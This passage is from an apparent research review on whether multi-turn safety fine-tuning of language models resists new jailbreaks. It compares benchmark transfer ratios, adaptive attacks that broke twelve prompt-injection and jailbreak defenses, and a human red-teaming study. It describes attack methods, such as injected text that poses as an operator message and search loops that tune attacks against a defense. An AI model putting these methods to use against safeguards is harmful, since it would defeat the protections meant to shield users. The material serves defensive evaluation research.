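Plain fine-tuning has the best MHJ ratios mainly because it did little against the familiar attacks. It removed about a third of AdvBench successes on Llama and a little over a quarter of MHJ successes, which is a mediocre defense. X-Boundary, by contrast, stopped 97.9% of the familiar attacks on Llama, but its 52.0% on MHJ is no better than plain fine-tuning's 55.1%. A developer who saw only the AdvBench column would have picked X-Boundary for its lead of almost 30 points and gained nothing against the human-written conversations in MHJ.

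X-Boundary's weak Qwen3 scores are probably due to its training not working well on that model, rather than to a failure to transfer to new attacks. Ma and colleagues had to rescale part of its training objective for Qwen3, whose internal representations are about 18 times larger than Llama's, and even then it reached only 68.0% on familiar attacks.

MTSA scored 70.9% on MHJ with Qwen3, close to the best new variant's 75.2% (the intervals overlap), but it also refused 38.4% of the harmless requests in one over-refusal test. On Llama it reached only 47.1%. The attack scripts were fixed, so these results cover MTSA's training objective but not the repeated red-teaming its designers paired with it.

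### How much the instructions contributed

The two new variants differ from the base model in both their training and their system prompt, which tells them to assess, decide and respond. Ma and colleagues also tested this prompt on a model with no further training. Adding the rule-rewarded prompt to Qwen3 raised its safe rate on MultiBreak from 23.8% to 66.8%, and training raised it to 97.6%. On MHJ, the prompt raised the safe rate from 22.3% to 46.9%, and training raised it to 75.2%. The prompt therefore accounts for more than half of the MultiBreak gain and nearly half of the MHJ gain, and those portions are not evidence about what fine-tuning teaches.

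On Llama the same prompt achieved much less, lifting MHJ from 38.0% to 44.3%, while the judge-rewarded prompt left it slightly lower, at 35.0%.

The transfer ratios measure the effect of training alone when the baseline is the prompted but untrained model. On MultiBreak, all four ratios are close to or above 0.9, so the gains from training carry over almost in full. The gains carry over less to MHJ, where the ratios are 0.26 for Llama and 0.59 for Qwen3 with rule-based rewards, and 0.60 and 0.49 respectively with judge-based rewards.

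### SafeMTData against Red Queen and Crescendo

The case does not depend on Ma and colleagues' varied data. Lu and colleagues trained models on SafeMTData, which did little against X-Teaming, and found that it worked well against two other attacks, Crescendo and Red Queen. Red Queen has 40 multi-turn scenarios in which the user claims to be preventing harm. A reader attacking the detective novel chatbot this way would say that a friend plans to spoil the ending at a book club, and ask what exactly the friend might give away so that someone can stop him.

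For a model trained on SafeMTData, Red Queen is a new generator (condition 3) and its cover story is a new tactic (condition 4). Crescendo also meets condition 3, but its tactics are close to ActorAttack's. The table shows attack success rates before and after plain supervised fine-tuning.

| Base model | ActorAttack | Red Queen | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% → 19.5% | 25.0% → 0.5% | 34.0% → 8.0% |
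| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% → 21.0% | 39.5% → 6.0% | 62.0% → 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% → 37.5% | 49.5% → 22.0% | 40.0% → 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.5% → 52.0% | 63.5% → 10.0% | 36.0% → 16.0% |

The transfer ratios run from 1.2 to 3.1 for Red Queen and from 1.0 to 2.0 for Crescendo. On all four models, training on ActorAttack's conversations cut Red Queen's success rate by a larger proportion than ActorAttack's own. Qwen2.5-14B is the oddest case, because training made it only slightly more resistant to ActorAttack but far more resistant to an attack it wasn't trained on. A model that had only memorized ActorAttack's patterns would have improved more against ActorAttack than against an unseen attack.

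The paper that introduced Red Queen also trained models on preference pairs, and Lu and colleagues also applied this method to SafeMTData. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell to 17.5% for ActorAttack, 5.0% for Red Queen and 14.0% for Crescendo, giving ratios of about 1.1 and 0.8. On Qwen2.5-14B, the method barely worked against any of the three attacks.

A general increase in refusals may explain some of these high ratios, but it can't explain all of the transfer. Lu and colleagues warn that heavy over-refusal makes attack success rates unreliable, and after plain fine-tuning their Llama model refused 57.3% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 13.7%. But X-Boundary, trained partly on the same multi-turn data, reduced attack success on Llama to 1.0% for Red Queen and 10.0% for Crescendo, while refusals rose to only 28.7% on that test and from 6.8% to 8.4% on another.

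A less obvious problem is that single-message training data may account for much of the gain. Lu and colleagues tested their method in stages on Qwen2.5-7B, first training it only on ordinary harmful questions and then adding the multi-turn data.

| Training data | ActorAttack | Red Queen | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% |
| Single-message only | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% |
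| Single-message and multi-turn | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% |

More than four fifths of the drop in Red Queen's success rate, and almost two thirds of the drop in Crescendo's, came before the model was trained on any multi-turn attacks. These two attacks may be easy to stop with any extra safety training, which would make them weak tests of whether the gains from multi-turn training carry over to other attacks.

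The last step of the table still gives a fair estimate of transfer. Adding conversations made with ActorAttack cut ActorAttack's remaining success by 75%, Red Queen's by 52% and Crescendo's by 60%, so the multi-turn data's transfer ratio is about 0.7 for Red Queen and 0.8 for Crescendo. These ratios are based on small counts. Lu and colleagues' percentages fit 200 Red Queen conversations and 50 Crescendo goals, so successes would have fallen from 23 to 11 for Red Queen and from 15 to 6 for Crescendo.

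These results are hard to reconcile with SafeMTData's near-total failure against X-Teaming. On versions of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on SafeMTData cut Red Queen's success by 85% in Lu and colleagues' tests, but cut X-Teaming's by only 2% in Rahman and colleagues' tests. Both attacks were new to the model, so newness alone can't explain the difference. X-Teaming may be a stronger attack, since it revises its messages as it goes, while Red Queen relies on a fixed stock of scenarios. If so, fine-tuning on SafeMTData generalizes well enough to protect against a weaker unfamiliar attack.

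### MUSE-D and attacks from a different writer

Yan and colleagues used Wizard-Vicuna-30B to write the MUSE-A conversations for training, and GPT-4o to write the ActorAttack and Chain of Attack (CoA) conversations for testing. The training goals came from the BeaverTails dataset and the test goals from HarmBench. Learning to spot Wizard-Vicuna's prose, or to refuse a familiar list of topics, would therefore have helped a model little on the test.

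Transfer was weaker on Llama-3-70B than on the two smaller models, where it was nearly complete or better. Fine-tuning the 70B model cut MUSE-A's success rate from 44.5% to 5.5%, ActorAttack's from 13.0% to 4.0% and CoA's from 11.0% to 3.0%, for transfer ratios of about 0.8. The training conversations came from attacks on Llama-3-8B, so the 70B test combined a new base model (condition 2) with new generators (condition 3).

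Yan and colleagues' scoring follows each turn with a plain restatement of the harmful question, so it remains a worry that the model may have learned only to refuse that familiar last message. If that explained the whole result, standard preference training should have worked as well as MUSE-D. On Qwen2.5-7B, ActorAttack succeeded 38.5% of the time after standard training and 14.5% after MUSE-D, which also trains on earlier turns from which the attack search often went on to succeed. Assuming both versions learned from the same final questions, the extra protection came from recognizing trouble earlier in the conversation, which this position says a model can learn to do.

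Ma and colleagues re-ran MUSE-D without the restated question, training on their five families. Qwen3's safe rate rose from 23.8% to 91.0% on MultiBreak and from 22.3% to 61.5% on MHJ, but Llama's rose by only seven points on MHJ. The settings differed, however, because they trained Qwen3 on a selection of MUSE-D's training pairs in which 89% of the preferred replies were refusals, after a mixture with 32% had no effect.

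Yan and colleagues also tested single-message attacks, and how well the gains carried over depended on how the request was disguised. The success rate of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording a request, fell from 9.5% to 0% on Llama-3-8B and from 19.0% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, fell only from 27.5% to 26.0% on Llama and from 35.5% to 31.5% on Qwen. Translating the request into other languages worked 80.0% of the time on Llama before training and 42.5% after, but the rate on Qwen stayed at about 75%. What the models learned about harmful intent seems to apply best to requests written in ordinary prose, in a language used in the training.

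*Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that fine-tuning two models on safe multi-turn conversations lowered the success rate of the paper's own attack. But the test goals overlap with the training goals, so the result is poor evidence of transfer.

### How new the unseen attacks are

MHJ is the most demanding of the outside tests, but two attack tactics used in training came from its paper, which may have inflated the scores. Ma and colleagues publish a single figure for the whole set, and a breakdown by tactic would be needed to show how much. If, for example, the judge-rewarded Llama model stopped 90% of the conversations that use those two tactics and 60% of the rest, the 60% would be the better measure of transfer.

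MultiBreak has a different connection to the training data, through its authors. Six of the seven also wrote SEMA, and five of those six also co-wrote *ShallowDefend*. People who build an attack and a benchmark in the same year may well reuse an attacker model, a list of goals or a way of phrasing things. Ma and colleagues report no check for such overlap. The near-perfect scores on MultiBreak (99.2% for the judge-rewarded Llama model) would mean less if part of the benchmark were effectively SEMA. CoSafe has no such link, as a different group published it in 2024, but base models already score above 80% on it, so it provides little evidence that the gains carry over.

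Ma and colleagues' use of static replay may also favor the defended model. Suppose the third message to the detective novel chatbot begins, "Since the butler's alibi turned out to be false." If the chatbot refused to discuss the alibi at the second turn, this message no longer makes sense, and another refusal is the natural response. The scoring also helps the defense a little, because the verdict covers only the final reply. A model that gave something away at turn four and then refused at turn five would count as safe.

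Finally, the harmless conversations in Ma and colleagues' training data differ in subject from the attacks, because they come from UltraChat while every attack has a goal from AdvBench. A model could do well in training by refusing whenever the subject sounds dangerous, and this would carry over to any attack on a dangerous subject, whichever generator or person wrote it. The rule-rewarded Llama model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in one test, so it has probably learned to do this to some extent.

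### What the discounts leave

Most of these objections do not undermine the gains against other automated attacks. Even if half of MultiBreak turned out to be SEMA attacks, there would still be gains against Red Queen, Crescendo, ActorAttack and CoA, across models from three companies and with training data from three research groups. Two of the groups got the effect from plain supervised fine-tuning, which was a baseline and not the method they were promoting. After allowing for single-message data, a ratio of about 0.7 to 0.8 seems a reasonable guess for automated attacks of moderate strength. X-Teaming is the clear exception, at least for models trained on SafeMTData, and Ma and colleagues did not test their models against it.

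The trained models are much weaker against human-written conversations. Between a quarter and three fifths of the gain from training alone carried over, with some help from the two borrowed tactics. The best trained Llama model still gave a harmful final answer in 28.9% of MHJ conversations, compared with 0.8% on MultiBreak. For the best trained Qwen3 model, the rates were 24.8% and 2.4%. A person attacking either model live could start from the same 537 MHJ conversations, see which ones came close, and continue from those.

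## The case that only adaptive attackers can test a defense

In almost all the tests described so far, researchers trained a model to refuse, then ran an attack that had been built before the defense. Outside the laboratory, a company releases a model first, and people who want something from it then look for whatever gets past that version. "The Attacker Moves Second," by Nasr and colleagues, argues that developers learn very little from a test that ignores this order.

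The standard comes from computer security, where a defense counts as robust if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, can't reliably get through it. Security researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule associated with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military cryptography. They assume this because a defense that depends on secrecy stops working as soon as one attacker figures it out. The assumption is also realistic for multi-turn safety fine-tuning, since the training datasets SafeMTData and XGuard-Train are public.

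Suppose the publisher of the detective novel trains its chatbot on transcripts of readers who asked about the butler, then tests it on more such transcripts, and the chatbot passes. A reader who knows about the training will avoid mentioning the butler, and the publisher can't tell from the test how the chatbot will respond.

### The lesson from adversarial images

Most of the evidence for this position comes from image recognition. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers proposed many defenses against such images. According to Nasr and colleagues, other researchers regularly used variants of simple, well-known attacks to break the defenses published at top conferences.

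The attacks took little effort because a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attack program nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, keeps the total change small, and repeats. A person still had to study the defense and write code that fitted it, but the program did the rest. Images made for the new classifier fooled it, even though images made for the old one might not.

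Training on adversarial images made models meaningfully robust when researchers computed new attacks against the current model at every training step, but only to the kind of alteration used in training. When they trained on a fixed set of attacks computed in advance, the protection quickly failed against an adaptive attacker.

Language models have no attack as efficient as those used in image research. GCG's automated search takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers have responded by taking shortcuts, either reusing lists of old jailbreaks or running a generic attack on a small compute budget without fitting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of language models to be in a worse state than it was in image research a decade ago.

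### Attacks fitted to twelve defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defenses. Only two of the defenses target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. For instance, if the publisher's chatbot could read customer reviews, a review might instruct it to reveal the culprit to the next visitor.

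All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each one comes to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes new ones. The candidates can come from a program that follows gradients (the method used on images), a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search program that keeps mutating its best attempts, or a person.

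For the reinforcement learning attack, the researchers gave the methods section of the paper describing the defense to a language model with no safety training. The model made five attempts per session, receiving the target's reply and a score after each, for 32 sessions per target. The researchers also used the scores to update the model's weights, so it got better at attacking that defense. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model rated the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries.

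Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the defended model:

- White-box access gives the attacker the weights and internal states, and with them the gradients.
- Black-box access with logits gives only the outputs and the scores the model assigned to possible next tokens.
- Generation-only access gives just the finished text, which is what an ordinary chatbot user sees.

The table shows the best attack result against each defense. For most of the injection defenses, this is the search attack's success rate on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar.

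| Defense | How it works | Target | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimized safety wording to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | Every case tested |
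| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text | Injection | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Injection | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the system twice and compares its actions | Injection | 95% |

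The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. The 12 defenses are not a random sample, and the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. Those choices would make a ranking of the defenses unfair, but one working attack is enough to show that a defense can be broken.

A faulty judge could have inflated the results, since an attacker that optimizes a score will also find flaws in the scoring. Against StruQ, which is meant to stop outsiders from making a model print a chosen phrase, the attacker did raise its score just by repeating text many times. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all the attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

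The search attack against MELON succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B with no knowledge of the defense, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its paper and code. Knowing the design helped, but persistent search accounted for most of the attack's success. This weakens the case for requiring a custom attack for every defense and strengthens the case against testing with small search budgets.

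The headline result also depends on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini with no defense, AgentDojo's standard prewritten attack never succeeded, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A researcher testing a new defense on GPT-5 Mini with the prewritten attack would have measured 0% and might have credited the defense. But the search attack fell short of 90% on this model with every defense, and Spotlighting reduced its success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close the gap, though they didn't test this.

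### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of its 40 challenges, all built on AgentDojo, competitors wrote text that a model would encounter while doing a task for someone else. They could watch the model's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, then revise and resubmit. Shorter successful texts earned more points.

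At least one human competitor succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search attack got one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search attack.

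The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. With MELON, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would mean about 28 times as many submissions per success. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard added, and from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting added. These defenses are unlikely to have helped attackers that much. The rates probably also reflect who attempted each challenge and how often they resubmitted a text that had already worked.

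The competition included no multi-turn jailbreaks. Competitors planted a text and saw what the model did, so they could not build up trust or change the subject over a conversation.

### Defenses that trained on attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign matter most here because all three train the model on attacks. They used a mixture of simple rules and optimization to generate the adversarial examples, in the hope that training on a varied enough set would also protect against attacks outside it. Ma and colleagues hope for similar generalization from their five attack families.

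StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. In its original test, an attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Nasr and colleagues kept that test and let their reinforcement learning attacker add text to the start of the data. The attacker succeeded in every case, usually by making the added text look like a message from the system's operator.

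MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that its developers fine-tuned against standard, template-based prompt injections. They reported that AgentDojo's prewritten attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also ran both attacks on the original Llama-3.3-70B. The success rate of the prewritten attack, which is close to what MetaSecAlign trained on, fell from 35% on the original model to 5% on MetaSecAlign. The search attack's success rate fell from 100% to 96%, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.05. This ratio understates the improvement, as it does for any attack that succeeds nearly every time. The median number of queries before the search attack's first success rose from 14 to 37.

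Of the three, Circuit Breakers is the closest to the defenses in this literature. It targets jailbreaks, and Ren and colleagues found it effective against ActorAttack. But the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it on 100% of the HarmBench goals tested. The score for this attack combined the verdict of HarmBench's classifier with the probability the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. Computing that probability requires access to the model's token scores, so the result applies directly to open models and less directly to chatbots available only through a company's interface.

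Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern as in image recognition. Training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist them, but an attacker who can optimize against the finished model finds others that work.

### Applying the result to conversations

None of the 12 defenses used synthetic multi-turn dialogues, so the claim that multi-turn safety fine-tuning would also fail rests on an analogy. Some of the assumptions behind that analogy are better supported than others.

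The argument applies to multi-turn fine-tuning only if it is the same sort of defense as the three that failed. It is the same in the respect that matters to Nasr and colleagues, because SafeMTData and XGuard-Train are fixed sets of conversations. Ma and colleagues' method is a partial exception because the model learns from its own replies, but the attacker's messages still come from a script.

The analogy also depends on the defenses having failed because they were trained on a fixed set of attacks, not because prompt injection is especially hard to stop, and here it is weaker. An injected instruction, such as an order to delete a file, may be harmless in itself and wrong only because the user didn't ask for it. A jailbreak asks for content that is dangerous whoever asks, so a model could in principle catch it by checking what it is about to write. Two of the three trained defenses target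 injection, so their failures don't show whether that check would hold up. The third, Circuit Breakers, targets jailbreaks, and it failed completely. RPO adds some support because its developers optimized its safety wording against existing jailbreaks, although it leaves the model's weights alone. Circuit Breakers and RPO are therefore the only two relevant cases out of 12.

An attacker can do at least as much with a conversation as with a single message, because an attacker facing a chatbot with multi-turn training can still send it just one message. Rahman and colleagues found that neither SafeMTData nor XGuard-Train made a consistent difference to disguised single-message requests, so there is little reason to think that either would stop the attack that beat Circuit Breakers. Such an attack would bypass the multi-turn training without showing what the model had learned about conversations,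 but anyone relying on the model would still be exposed to it.

Conversations make the attacker's search slower because each attempt takes several messages, and a refusal stays in the context and may make the next refusal more likely. The attacker can start a new conversation, but then has to go through the early turns again.

Finally, the attacker needs enough access and patience. People who download an open model have full access to it. For a closed chatbot, the search attack is the better guide, because against MetaSecAlign it relied on the system's visible behavior and typically needed a few dozen queries. A provider that watches for repeated attempts might notice the attack before it succeeds.

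Together, these assumptions make it likely that a determined attacker could break a model trained on SafeMTData or XGuard-Train. We can infer much less from them about how long that would take, or whether the training made the model any harder to break.

A direct test would be more conclusive than the analogy, but as of October 2026 no one appears to have published one in which researchers designed an attacker to beat a particular multi-turn fine-tuned model. Ma and colleagues used static replay, and Rahman and colleagues' light tuning of X-Teaming falls short of giving an attacker the training recipe and letting it learn from its failures. The experiment would be fairly cheap because researchers could use the models that Rahman and colleagues released, training one attacker against the XGuard model and another, with the same budget, against the control.

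### X-Teaming on a larger budget

The existing evidence covers only one half of adaptive attacking, the "effort to spare". Rahman and colleagues ran X-Teaming against Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on SafeMTData, changing one limit on the attack's budget at a time.

With ten plans per goal and no rewriting of messages, X-Teaming succeeded on 19.5% of goals when conversations could have up to two turns, 92.7% with up to eight, and 87.8% with up to ten. Allowing rewriting also raised the success rate. With ten plans and seven turns, one rewriting attempt raised it from 70.7% to 92.7%, and two raised it to 97.6%, the same rate as 40 plans without rewriting. With more attempts, it fell to 90.2%.

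If the test set had 41 goals, the small reversals at the top are differences of only two or three goals, which are noise. Going from seven turns to eight would have added nine goals, which is suspiciously many for one extra message, so two runs with identical settings might differ by a fair amount. The overall rise is still much too large to be noise.

The 19.5% shouldn't be reassuring, though, because it mostly reflects a weakened attack. Two turns leave X-Teaming hardly any room to set a scene before making the harmful request. A developer who tested the SafeMTData model only with two-turn conversations would have reported a robust defense.

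A more basic limitation of these experiments is that Rahman and colleagues didn't publish the same curves for the model before training. A bigger budget helps an attacker against any model, so to measure what the defense contributed, we'd need to know how much it increased the budget an attacker needs.

The *X-Teaming* project page lists the average effort behind successful attacks. They took 2.71 plans against Llama-3-8B-Instruct as Meta released it and 2.14 against the version trained on SafeMTData. The average number of turns was almost identical, at 4.55 and 4.52. The comparison is imperfect because the averages leave out goals where the attack failed, which happened more often on the released model. Still, they provide no evidence that training on SafeMTData made successful attacks take more effort.

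### Two sets of figures for the same models

For the fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Rahman and colleagues' paper contains two sets of X-Teaming success rates.

| Safety data added | Figure in the text | Figure in the results table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| SafeMTData | 49.1% | 93.7%, full budget |
| XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 52.2%, full budget |

According to a note to the results table, the two higher figures come from X-Teaming's full configuration of 50 plans, ten turns and five rewriting attempts, whereas the default is ten plans, seven turns and four attempts. The project page repeats the results table but leaves out the lower figures. Neither set looks like a typing error, because each matches the averages given alongside it in the paper. The paper doesn't confirm it, but the most likely explanation is that the text has the results at the default budget and that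 the researchers later reran the two defended models at full budget without revising the text.

The control model's 80.5% isn't marked as a full-budget result in either place. Read literally, the results table compares defended models under a heavy attack with an undefended model under a lighter one. That explains how SafeMTData could seem to make the model worse, with attack success rising from 80.5% to 93.7%. It also makes XGuard-Train look less effective than it probably is.

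SafeMTData's transfer ratio for X-Teaming depends heavily on which of the paper's figures are used. Training on SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success on this model by 80%. According to the figures in the text, it cut X-Teaming's success by 39%, which gives a ratio of about 0.49. With the figures in the results table, the ratio is −0.21. Only the figures in the text show SafeMTData giving much protection against X-Teaming, since the reduction on Qwen-2.5-7B was 2%.

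If the lower figures do come from the default budget, the two sets together come closest to showing how attack success changes with budget for a model with multi-turn training. The figure for the control model at full budget is missing, but it was probably close to 100%, because Rahman and colleagues report on the project page that the full configuration succeeded on every validation goal against most of the released models they tested. On that assumption, XGuard-Train cut X-Teaming's success by 72% at the default budget and about 48% at the full one, while SafeMTData cut it by 39% and about 6%.

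XGuard-Train did better here than a simple calculation would predict. If every plan had the same independent chance of success, going from 10 plans to 50 would have raised the attack's success rate from 22.6% to about 72%, even without the extra turns. The actual rate was 52.2%. Some goals must have been much harder than others for X-Teaming to achieve, and perhaps impossible. Another attacker might have achieved them, but against this one attack the training seems to have done more than delay success.

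### Many rounds against a defender with no memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares single attempts with repeated ones on newer models. Language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios, and the attacker sees how the defender responded and changes its approach for up to 15 rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round alone and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds.

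The defenders had no memory of earlier rounds, so the 15 rounds were closer to separate attempts than to a conversation. The extra attempts alone might explain most of the difference. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 14% of the time. Comparing the 15 rounds with 15 attempts by an attacker who never saw the replies would show whether adapting helped.

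Other results from the benchmark support Nasr and colleagues' position more clearly. Pooling the successes of three attacker models gave up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best model alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of what a small group would find. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The overall rate for Opus therefore understates the risk from an attacker who knows about that scenario.

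The benchmark tests general-purpose models acting as agents that read untrusted content, and its comparison does not isolate the effect of any special multi-turn training. Its overall attack success rates are far lower than those in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, which allowed hundreds of queries per target.

### Training with the attacker in the loop

The history of adversarial images suggests that a defense should hold up better if the attacks used in training change along with the model. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender at the same time. They report that the resulting defender resists strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models.

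This fits Nasr and colleagues' account, since Paulus and colleagues also blame the weakness of standard safety training on its fixed data. But the claim is about relative robustness, and a defender can be better than its predecessors and still lose to a patient attacker. Training also has to stop at some point, after which the defender is as fixed as any other model and a new attacker can optimize against it.

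AdvGame doesn't settle the multi-turn question either. Its attacker rewrites a single request, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited it to natural language, reasoning that other defenses can catch strings of gibberish. Image researchers found that this sort of training protects against the kind of attack used in training. A defender trained against reworded requests may therefore not be particularly good at detecting where a six-turn conversation is going.

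### What it costs to break a defense

The best reply to Nasr and colleagues is that most attackers are weaker than the strongest possible one. Someone who types a few messages out of curiosity will give up long before the 800th query. If training increases the time a jailbreak takes from five minutes to an afternoon, fewer people will get one, and a provider will have more time to notice those who keep trying. A defense can be worth having even if it is breakable, as locks and spam filters are.

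Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this. They call detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and they say they studied whether defenses can be broken, not how hard it is to break them. But they won't call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different threats. A company worried about casual misuse should care about the average effort an attack takes, while one worried about a well-funded group that needs a single dangerous answer should care whether that answer can be obtained at all.

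MetaSecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, an improvement that would hardly deter someone running an automated attack. Defenses may also make a system less useful to legitimate users. PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%.

Making attacks harder works best when every attacker has to put in the effort. If one reader spends a weekend getting the murderer's name out of the publisher's chatbot and then posts it online, everyone else can learn it without attacking the chatbot. Sharing a jailbreak that works on many goals, or an attacker model trained against a defense, also saves other attackers effort.

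Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing success rates across a range of budgets, for the same attack on the model before and after training. The useful quantity is the distance between the two curves at a given success rate *q*:

cost multiplier(*q*) = budget needed to reach *q* after training ÷ budget needed to reach *q* before training

Suppose training cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 2%, and attempts are independent. An attacker then needs 35 attempts instead of 7 to succeed on half the goals, or five times as many. If researchers test only at 100 attempts, they'll find success rates of almost 100% before training and 87% after, and might conclude that the training was nearly useless. If they test the same defense only at five attempts, they'll find 41% before and 10% after, and might conclude that the training nearly solved the problem.

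The shape of the curve would also help show whether the defense blocks some attacks or only delays them. If the trained model's curve keeps climbing toward 100%, the defense only slows the attacker down. A curve that levels off at 50% suggests that some goals have become unreachable, at least for that attack. But the plateau may only reflect the limits of the attack. Nasr and colleagues' search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, and in the scenarios where it never succeeded, at least one person in the competition did.

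## What human red-teamers show

Most of the evidence on multi-turn safety fine-tuning comes from automated attacks and prewritten conversations, because skilled human attackers are slow and expensive. A developer who relies on these tests assumes they predict what a capable person could do in an afternoon. In the largest published comparison, from 2024, the automated tests of the time were poor predictors of what human attackers could do.

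### The 2024 study

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, commissioned experienced red-teamers to attack four defended models, using 240 goals from HarmBench. Nearly all of them had tested at least three leading language models before release. They worked through a chat interface, with no access to weights or token scores, and could take as many turns as they liked.

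Each goal went to one person, who had up to 30 minutes. If that person got only part of the harmful answer, a second person started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected one, a third person got 30 minutes, and a second reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then judged the approved conversations and rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defense. As the paper describes it, the process ended if the first person failed outright, so most goals did not get three tries.

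All four defenses started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR and CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, both use circuit breaking. LAT trains the model while disturbing its internal activations, and DERTA teaches it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

| Defense | Human ASR | Six automated attacks combined | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
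| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developer's own tests) | 16.5 minutes |

The combined figure counts a goal as met if any of the six automated attacks succeeded. Human red-teamers' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on the three open models. The comparison for CYGNET is less exact because Li and colleagues took the automated results from the developer's paper.

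The automated attacks ranked the three open defenses in the right order but were much worse at showing how large the differences were. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong under automated attack, with 20 and 24 goals broken. People broke 124 goals on RR and 181 on LAT, so no fixed correction would turn the automated figures into the human ones.

The red-teamers' comments help explain their lead. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain words came up, and several people worked out which words to avoid. One person had relied on a particular trick against CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on LAT, and came up with another. The automated attacks ran on default settings and were not tailored to the defense in this way.

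Li and colleagues also found that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn. Nobody asked the red-teamers to try with a single message, so the goals may not have required a conversation.

### Limits of the comparison

None of the four defenses Li and colleagues tested involved fine-tuning on synthetic multi-turn dialogues, though the study is often cited as evidence about multi-turn defenses. They also left out defenses that developers had optimized against a particular attack, a rule that would probably have excluded a model trained on ActorAttack's conversations. Their results show how defenses built mainly for single messages fare against conversations, which is the problem multi-turn fine-tuning is meant to fix.

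The published results also don't include human red-teamers' success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any added defense, so we can't tell how much protection each defense gave against them. One red-teamer had the impression that LAT was only "marginally more difficult to break" than ordinary Llama 3.

The automated attacks also all used a single message, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using people from the effect of holding a conversation. Results on circuit breaking from other papers help to separate them. The six single-message attacks together broke 8.3% of goals. Ren and colleagues' ActorAttack, which is automated but holds a conversation, broke 28%. People broke 51.7%, and the reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, which could use the model's token scores, broke every goal tested. The goals, judges and budgets differ, so the gaps are only a rough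 guide, but a good part of the human lead in 2024 probably came from being allowed more than one message.

Practice may have affected the results too. The comments suggest that at least some people attacked RR before DERTA, and CYGNET before LAT. If they got better as they went, RR's low rate is partly due to their inexperience.

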